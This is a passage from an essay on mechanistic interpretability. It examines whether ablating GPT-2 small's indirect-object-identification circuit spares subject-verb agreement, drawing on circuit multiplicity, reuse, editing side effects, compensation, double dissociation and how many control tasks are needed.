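A failed test is evidence that the tested circuit isn't specific to IOI. It doesn't show that GPT-2 small has no such circuit, because several circuits may reproduce the same behaviour.

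Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough to check exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. On average, a circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in more than 500 consistent ways. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

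These toy networks may exaggerate the problem. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on up to four logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations fell as the number of gates rose. A language model has to fit far more tasks into its weights.

Searches on GPT-2 can also find more than one circuit for IOI. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for a circuit made of connections, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each scored 100% on IOI by itself, and removing either one left the model at about 46%. Both look sufficient and necessary, so IOI sentences give no reason to prefer one to the other. Measuring agreement could give a good reason, if ablating one circuit spared agreement and ablating the other didn't.

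The model may not normally use some of these circuits to do the task. Chen and colleagues found 20 circuits with only 11 connections in common, and three of those 11 were enough for 86.7% accuracy. The three connections run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to head 10.7 (a Negative Name Mover), and from head 10.7 to the output. In this circuit, head 10.7 receives no information about where to attend, so it probably attends equally to every word and lowers each word's score. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so John's score would fall further, leaving "Mary" with the higher score.

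If that reading is right, the circuit gets the answer in a way the model doesn't normally use. In the intact model, head 10.7 makes the right answer *less* likely. Cutting any one of the three connections breaks the chain, yet the full model still scores at least 99.8%. Cutting any two lowers accuracy to about 31%, which is odd, since one cut should already have disabled the chain. A circuit like this might pass a specificity test without showing that the model's usual way of doing IOI is specific.

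Circuits that look different may also be partial descriptions of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 sequence-copying circuits from five models, some using common words and others using rare words. The circuits differed in structure, but a core shared by most of them recovered at least 99% of their performance in every model except the smallest. Swapping internal activations between common and rare words made no reliable difference. If IOI circuits are like this, an alternative to Wang and colleagues' circuit would probably rely on much the same mechanism and also fail the test.

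Another circuit might pass the test, which is a reason to test other circuits but doesn't change the result for the one that failed. Searching through many circuits for one whose ablation leaves agreement intact has the same problem as searching through 127 combinations of heads, so any circuit found this way needs to be tested on new control tasks.

### Is reuse a strength?

A defender of the circuit could reply that specificity is the wrong criterion. Li and Subramani themselves consider the possibility that training may favour reusable operations that support many behaviours, which could partly explain why models cope with new situations. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) proposes that this would happen because training data often comes from many sources that share a mechanism, as when programs in different languages perform the same computation.

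de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, provide the best evidence for this reply. They gave 13 models the same sums in numerals and in words, and identified the 1% of MLP units that mattered most for each format. The more a format's units overlapped with those for numerals, the better the models did on it.

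| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeral circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Models with more overlap were also more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), although the trend in Italian wasn't significant. The pattern held for individual sums too. When a model barely used its numeral circuit on a sum written in words, it almost always got the sum wrong. It was right more often when it did use the circuit, but still often failed.

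This is a good argument that reuse can be valuable, but it doesn't support the claim that the circuit is specific. A researcher who makes this argument accepts that the claim is false, and should stop using "the IOI circuit" to mean a part dedicated to that task.

The evidence also covers only sharing between formats of the same problem. We would expect a model to benefit from handling "2 + 5" and "two plus five" in the same way, but IOI and agreement are different problems. The reply has some merit if they share an operation. If two unrelated functions happen to occupy the same head, or the ablation disrupted the model more generally, the model isn't reusing anything and there is no generalization to explain. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure whether two formats engage the same units but can't infer what those units compute.

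Reuse is a problem for anyone who wants to remove a behaviour, because removing a part that other tasks share also harms the model's performance on those tasks. The harm is greater when the part contributes more to the model's general abilities.

### The cost of editing through a shared circuit

In this scenario, deleting the IOI heads to stop a model from tracking indirect objects would also leave it unable to choose between "is" and "are". The stakes are higher when the target is a dangerous ability. Removing it may ruin useful skills, or the developer may abandon the edit because of that damage.

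Li and Subramani cite two papers from 2023 that warned about this. Hase and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that knowing where a model causally relies on a fact doesn't straightforwardly show where to edit it. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, in *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models*, found that editing techniques can have low specificity.

More recent work suggests that the problem persists and gets much worse as edits accumulate. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) made a series of edits to teach coding models about changes to programming interfaces, then tested them on unrelated tasks with five attempts at each. Models edited with a method called GRACE still solved 81–95% of these tasks, while those edited with a form of fine-tuning solved 33–40%. Models edited with four other methods, including ROME and MEMIT, solved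 almost none.

These methods change weights rather than ablate circuits, so the results don't show that shared circuits caused the damage. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) points to another cause. After an edit, prompts that shared words with the edited fact changed more than prompts that didn't, even though both asked about unrelated facts. An editor who removes the IOI circuit should therefore include control sentences full of the same names and verbs, such as "Mary gave John the keys to the cabinet, which". (Here the model should prefer "were" or "was" according to which noun it takes "which" to describe, so a less ambiguous ending would be better for scoring.)

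Comparing a model before and after a change across large banks of prompts complements a planned control task, because it can find damage that nobody thought to look for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline for doing this. Its case studies include a model with ten ROME edits and one trained to forget *Harry Potter*.

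How to edit the model after a failed test depends on why the test failed. If the circuit was too wide, a smaller one may be safe to remove. If the heads have several functions in superposition, a finer edit may work, and research on unlearning supports trying one. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) found that ablating selected weights worked much better than ablating whole neurons, though backpropagation was better still at locating where to intervene. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) removes the components that many representations share before updating the weights, so that the update acts on what is particular to the unwanted fact. This worked much better than ablating individual elements.

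If IOI and agreement truly share an operation, removing it will harm agreement however precise the edit is. The remaining options are to intervene somewhere that only IOI depends on, if such a place exists, or to retrain the model afterwards. Mechanistic Validity notes that an ablated network has not adapted to the removal. Some further training on ordinary text might restore agreement, but it might also restore IOI.

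In very small networks, a proof can give a stronger guarantee than testing. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, prove that disabling a circuit removes one skill and preserves another for every input in a given region, including untested inputs. The proof requires a precise definition of the skill to be removed. Such a definition is possible for a logic gate and perhaps for IOI, but Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that real-world harms may not have one.

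## What a passed test would show

Suppose instead that GPT-2 small can no longer pick the right name without the IOI circuit, but still gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Suppose also that its accuracy on subject-verb agreement (SVA) falls no further than it does when a random set of heads is removed. The containment claim is then true for this one task, because the model still does agreement without the circuit.

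Most people would want to conclude more than that, either that the heads play no part in agreement or that other unrelated tasks would survive too. Both conclusions depend on how easily agreement breaks. For the first, the strength of the evidence is a ratio of two probabilities:

$$L = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{the circuit plays no part in agreement})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{the circuit contributes to agreement})}.$$

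Suppose, with invented numbers, that a circuit with no part in agreement passes the test 95% of the time. If agreement also survives 90% of the ablations that remove something it normally uses, $L$ is about 1.06 and a pass provides almost no evidence. If it survives only 20% of them, $L$ is 4.75.

### Is agreement too hard to break?

In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, removing circuits from GPT-2 Medium never substantially lowered subject-verb agreement, perhaps because of redundancy. To find each circuit, the researchers trained a mask over the weights of a single attention or MLP block until the weights it kept produced different outputs for singular and plural subjects. They then removed only those weights.

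This null result doesn't extend to GPT-2 small, the model that matters here. Removing the circuit in layer 6's attention block substantially lowered agreement on sentences with one distracting noun and on harder ones with two. Removing random sets of weights of the same size did no harm. The damage also looked fairly narrow. After "The surgeons behind the dancer", the model's 15 likeliest next tokens were of much the same kind as before, except that "are" and "have" were gone and "is" had appeared.

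The researchers also looked for weights that detect whether *any* noun is singular or plural, and found them in the early MLP blocks. Removing these weights brought agreement close to chance in both models, including GPT-2 Medium. Any redundancy is therefore probably in the later step, where the model uses the subject's number to choose a verb. Ablation lowered agreement slightly at layers 7 and 18 of GPT-2 Medium, and removing both circuits at once would be an obvious way to test for redundancy.

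### Circuits whose removal harms agreement

Africa found five heads in GPT-2 small, all in the first and last layers, that recur in every version of the agreement circuit. None of them is in the IOI circuit. Africa writes that performance "drops drastically" without them, but gives no figure. The result is also weak evidence about sentences like "The keys to the cabinet", because it comes from the basic prompts. In a prompt that consists of "Alice", the subject is the last word, so no head has to move its grammatical number from an earlier word.

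That may be why Africa's most influential heads are in the last layer while circuit probing points to the middle of the model. Both results include head 6.0, which belongs to Africa's 12-head circuit and is one of the three heads (with 6.3 and 6.7) that contribute most to the layer 6 circuit. Earlier work also linked 6.0 and three other heads to subjects and verbs, but Africa found no sign that the head's attention depends on the subject's number.

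*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* has the clearest figures, though for a different model, Pythia 1B. In the intact model, the agreement gap (the log-probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one) averaged 3.48. Replacing the output of a single head, 13.7, with its average cut the gap to 1.15, and doing the same to 18 MLP neurons as well cut it to 0.76. An ablation in this model that happened to include head 13.7 would therefore clearly shrink the gap, though it would perhaps affect forced-choice accuracy less.

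Models that differ only in their random seed can vary greatly in how much their subject-verb agreement depends on one head. The researchers scored each head by the lower of its necessity and its sufficiency, where sufficiency is how far the head's output from the opposite-number sentence switches the verb. Across ten training runs of Pythia-410M, the leading head's final score ranged from 32% to 88%. Wording also affects the results. The full Pythia 1B circuit had a sufficiency of 83% on sentences like "The guard near the doctors", but 42% when "often" came before the verb.

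Agreement can serve as a control task, but the experimenter has to show that ablating the right heads in GPT-2 small breaks it on the same sentences. This requires a positive control, an ablation that should harm agreement. The first MLP block would be a poor choice, because removing it would show only that the test can detect severe damage. Heads 6.0, 6.3 and 6.7 are a better choice, though it's a guess that ablating them whole would do moderate damage, since circuit probing removed only some of their weights. If agreement survives that ablation too, its survival without the IOI heads is very weak evidence that the circuit is specific to its task.

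### When later heads make up the loss

Later heads may also partly compensate for the ablated heads, as the Backup Name Mover Heads do on IOI. This requires no retraining, because removing a signal from the residual stream changes what later heads do on the same sentence. A head that normally adds little because the residual stream already contains the answer may add more when the answer is missing. Mechanistic Validity calls this the Hydra effect, after McGrath and colleagues' 2023 work, and lists it among the ways a test of necessity can mislead.

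Let $d$ be the preference for the right verb that the ablated heads normally supply, and $r$ the extra preference that other components supply once those heads are gone. The experimenter sees only the difference:

$$\Delta = d - r.$$

If the heads contribute 1.0 to a logit difference of 3.5 and later components make up 0.9 of that after ablation, the logit difference falls by only 0.1 and accuracy will hardly change. The circuit passes the test even though the intact model was using it for agreement. Ablating the whole IOI circuit also disables the Backup heads, so the compensation would have to come from the other 118 heads or the MLP blocks.

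One way to detect compensation by components outside the circuit is to record their outputs on the intact run and hold them at those values while ablating the 26 heads. If the preference for the right verb drops with these outputs frozen but not in the ordinary test, the heads were contributing and other components were compensating for their loss. If it doesn't drop, the heads might still contribute indirectly, because freezing the other components also blocks any effect the heads have through them.

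An ablation can also hide a contribution when components with opposite effects are ablated together and their effects cancel. The Pythia 1B circuit includes five neurons that push against the correct verb, and averaging them out raised the agreement gap by 24.7%. Ablating these along with some helpful neurons could leave the gap unchanged. The IOI circuit's two Negative Name Mover Heads could cause a similar cancellation on agreement. Ablating each class of heads separately would reveal it.

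A third possibility is that the IOI heads and some agreement heads $R$ do the same job in parallel, so that either set is enough. Writing $D$ for the accuracy lost, the experimenter can compute

$$I = D(C \cup R) - D(C) - D(R).$$

If ablating the IOI circuit lowers performance by 1 point, ablating $R$ lowers it by 10 and ablating both lowers it by 30, then $I$ is 19 points. That would be good evidence that each compensates when only the other is ablated.

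Compensation is not a problem if the goal is only to delete the circuit, because the model can still do agreement. A second edit could do more harm, though, since the model may already be relying on its backup components. The further experiments are needed to support the claim that the heads play no part in agreement, because compensation could hide their role.

### Why the result should hold in both directions

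Even with a sensitive control, the result could still be explained by IOI being more fragile than agreement. A double dissociation would address this. The idea comes from neuropsychology, where Tim Shallice set out its logic for patients with brain damage in *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988).

Suppose both tasks use the same resource, and IOI requires at least 80% of it while agreement requires at least 40%. An ablation that leaves 60% will ruin IOI and spare agreement, so the circuit will look specific even though nothing in the model is. But if the tasks differ only in how much of the resource they require, no ablation can ruin agreement and spare IOI, because leaving less than 40% ruins both. Finding such an ablation would complete a double dissociation and rule out the shared-resource explanation. The two ablations can differ in size, because the argument doesn't depend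 on how much of the resource each one removes.

For IOI and SVA, the second ablation has to target an agreement circuit. The layer 6 circuit in GPT-2 small is the best candidate because removing it is known to harm agreement and leaves most of the model intact. This ablation would also serve as the positive control. One IOI head, 6.9, is in the same attention block, so the experimenter should leave that head's weights in place during the ablation and then measure IOI.

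The circuit probing paper reports a crossed result in a small transformer that did two modular arithmetic tasks the researchers had designed. The tasks shared one intermediate value, and each also needed one of its own.

| Weights removed | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| For task 1's own result | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| For task 2's own result | 48% | 4.8% |
| For the shared result, found on task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
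| For the shared result, found on task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |

It is encouraging that the pattern matches the structure of the tasks, but it supports only the comparative claim, because the spared task was clearly harmed too. The researchers also made this result more likely by removing each task's own weights only from the one weight matrix where the two circuits were mostly distinct. When they instead erased all linearly readable information about each result from the residual stream, accuracy fell below 5% on both tasks every time. A test may therefore fail to find a double dissociation because the ablation was too broad.

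### Double dissociations without separate modules

Critics in neuropsychology have argued that even a crossed result proves less than it seems to. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examined a network that pronounces words through their meanings and has no separable components. Damage could still impair its pronunciation of abstract words more than concrete ones, or the reverse.

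*Commentary on Thomas* explains how this can happen. The concrete words had more semantic features, so they benefited more from the network's recurrent connections, which feed activity back into it. Damaging those connections hurt performance on concrete words more. Abstract words relied more on the feed-forward connections, so damaging those hurt performance on abstract words more, even though neither set of connections was dedicated to one kind of word.

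I read this as an objection to the exclusivity claim, which a double dissociation cannot establish. Plaut's two sets of connections did different work, and each mattered more to one kind of word. If the IOI heads mattered more to IOI than to agreement in the same way, the comparative claim would be true, but it would still be wrong to call them an IOI module.

A more practical worry is that a double dissociation could arise by chance. Plaut found that the effects of equal-sized lesions vary enough to cast doubt on conclusions from single patients. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, produced apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and a single mechanism, and argued that they were the tails of a bell curve. If one network is damaged many times, some lesions will by chance impair one task more, and others will impair the other more.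 An experimenter who tries hundreds of circuits and reports the best pair would likewise be selecting extreme cases. The experimenter should therefore fix both circuits in advance, and ablating each one should impair its own task more than the other, by a wider margin than ablating nearly any random set of heads does.

Dunn and Kirsner (2003), in *What can we infer from double dissociations?*, also question the inference. Their wider framework requires a stronger pattern, called a reversed association, in which scores on the two tasks rise together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others. That pattern implies at least two underlying processes, whereas an ordinary double dissociation can come from a single process if increasing it helps one task and harms the other.

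A language model could show a perfect double dissociation even if both tasks depend on a single process. Suppose that process is copying earlier words, and that too little copying ruins indirect object identification (IOI) while too much makes the model ignore grammar. The intact model copies a moderate amount and does both tasks well. An ablation that reduces copying would then damage only IOI, and one that increases it would damage only grammar.

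Ablating both circuits together would help to separate the explanations. Here are some invented accuracies:

| Ablated | IOI | SVA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 90% |
| IOI circuit | 50% | 89% |
| Agreement circuit | 98% | 60% |
| Both, if one setting explains everything | about 95% | about 85% |
| Both, if the processes are separate | about 50% | about 60% |

With one setting, the two changes should roughly cancel out. With separate processes, the model should fail both tasks.

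The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concluded that double dissociation can't reliably reveal cognitive structure "as an abstract principle", and that each case has to be judged on its merits alongside other evidence. That seems right. The IOI circuit has more of that other evidence than most patients' lesions do, because Wang and colleagues had already traced what the heads attend to and what they pass on before anyone proposed a cross-task test.

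### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers, and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game would still start.

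Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some stopped only one, so a one-way test would classify them as Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors. A pair with one of each forms a double dissociation.

Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, so removing one can break a single game just because the other games happen not to need its function. They doubt that the pattern would hold for other games. They also think they would have learned more if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation instead of running a whole game.

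IOI and agreement each involve many operations, so a circuit that IOI needs and agreement doesn't could be doing something much more general than either task. Repeat detection is an obvious candidate. A pass would therefore show that agreement doesn't need these heads, but not that "indirect object identification" is the right name for what they do.

The comparison is partly unfair to the IOI circuit, because Jonas and Kording lesioned transistors without a hypothesis about what any of them did, while the IOI heads come with a proposed algorithm. We can use that algorithm to predict which other tasks ablation should impair, such as continuing a repeated sequence. If ablation impairs those tasks but not subject-verb agreement, the result supports a description of the heads' function but also shows that the function isn't confined to IOI.

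### From a few tasks to all unrelated tasks

How many passes would justify saying that the circuit's removal leaves unrelated tasks unharmed? Suppose the experimenter defines a large collection of unrelated tasks, draws $n$ of them at random, and the circuit passes on every one. Let $s$ be the chance that a test detects harm when there is some. With 95% confidence, the share of tasks in the collection that the ablation harms is at most

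$$f_{\max} = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{s}.$$

| Tasks passed | Limit if tests detect all harm | Limit if tests detect half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | No limit |
| 5 | 45% | 90% |
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 30 | 10% | 19% |
| 59 | 5% | 10% |

If agreement is the only task tested, the circuit could therefore pass even though ablating it damages nearly every other task. Ten passes would still be compatible with harm to a quarter of the tasks in the collection, or half of them if the control tasks are as robust as agreement seems to be in GPT-2 Medium.

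These limits are also too generous for most real experiments, because researchers choose convenient control tasks instead of drawing them at random. Ten grammar tasks that depend on the same few heads might provide little more evidence than one. If there's only time for a handful, it makes more sense to pick tasks that differ from one another and have a real chance of failing. For the IOI circuit, number sequences and copying a name that occurs only once would be good choices.

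If the circuit passes on agreement and a few similar tasks, a researcher could reasonably say that ablating its 26 heads destroys IOI performance and reduces performance on each tested task by less than a stated amount. The researcher could also report how much the positive control reduced performance on the same tasks. Claiming that the ablation leaves unrelated tasks unharmed would require testing dozens of varied tasks. The claim that the heads are used only for IOI is already false for several of them, regardless of the agreement result.
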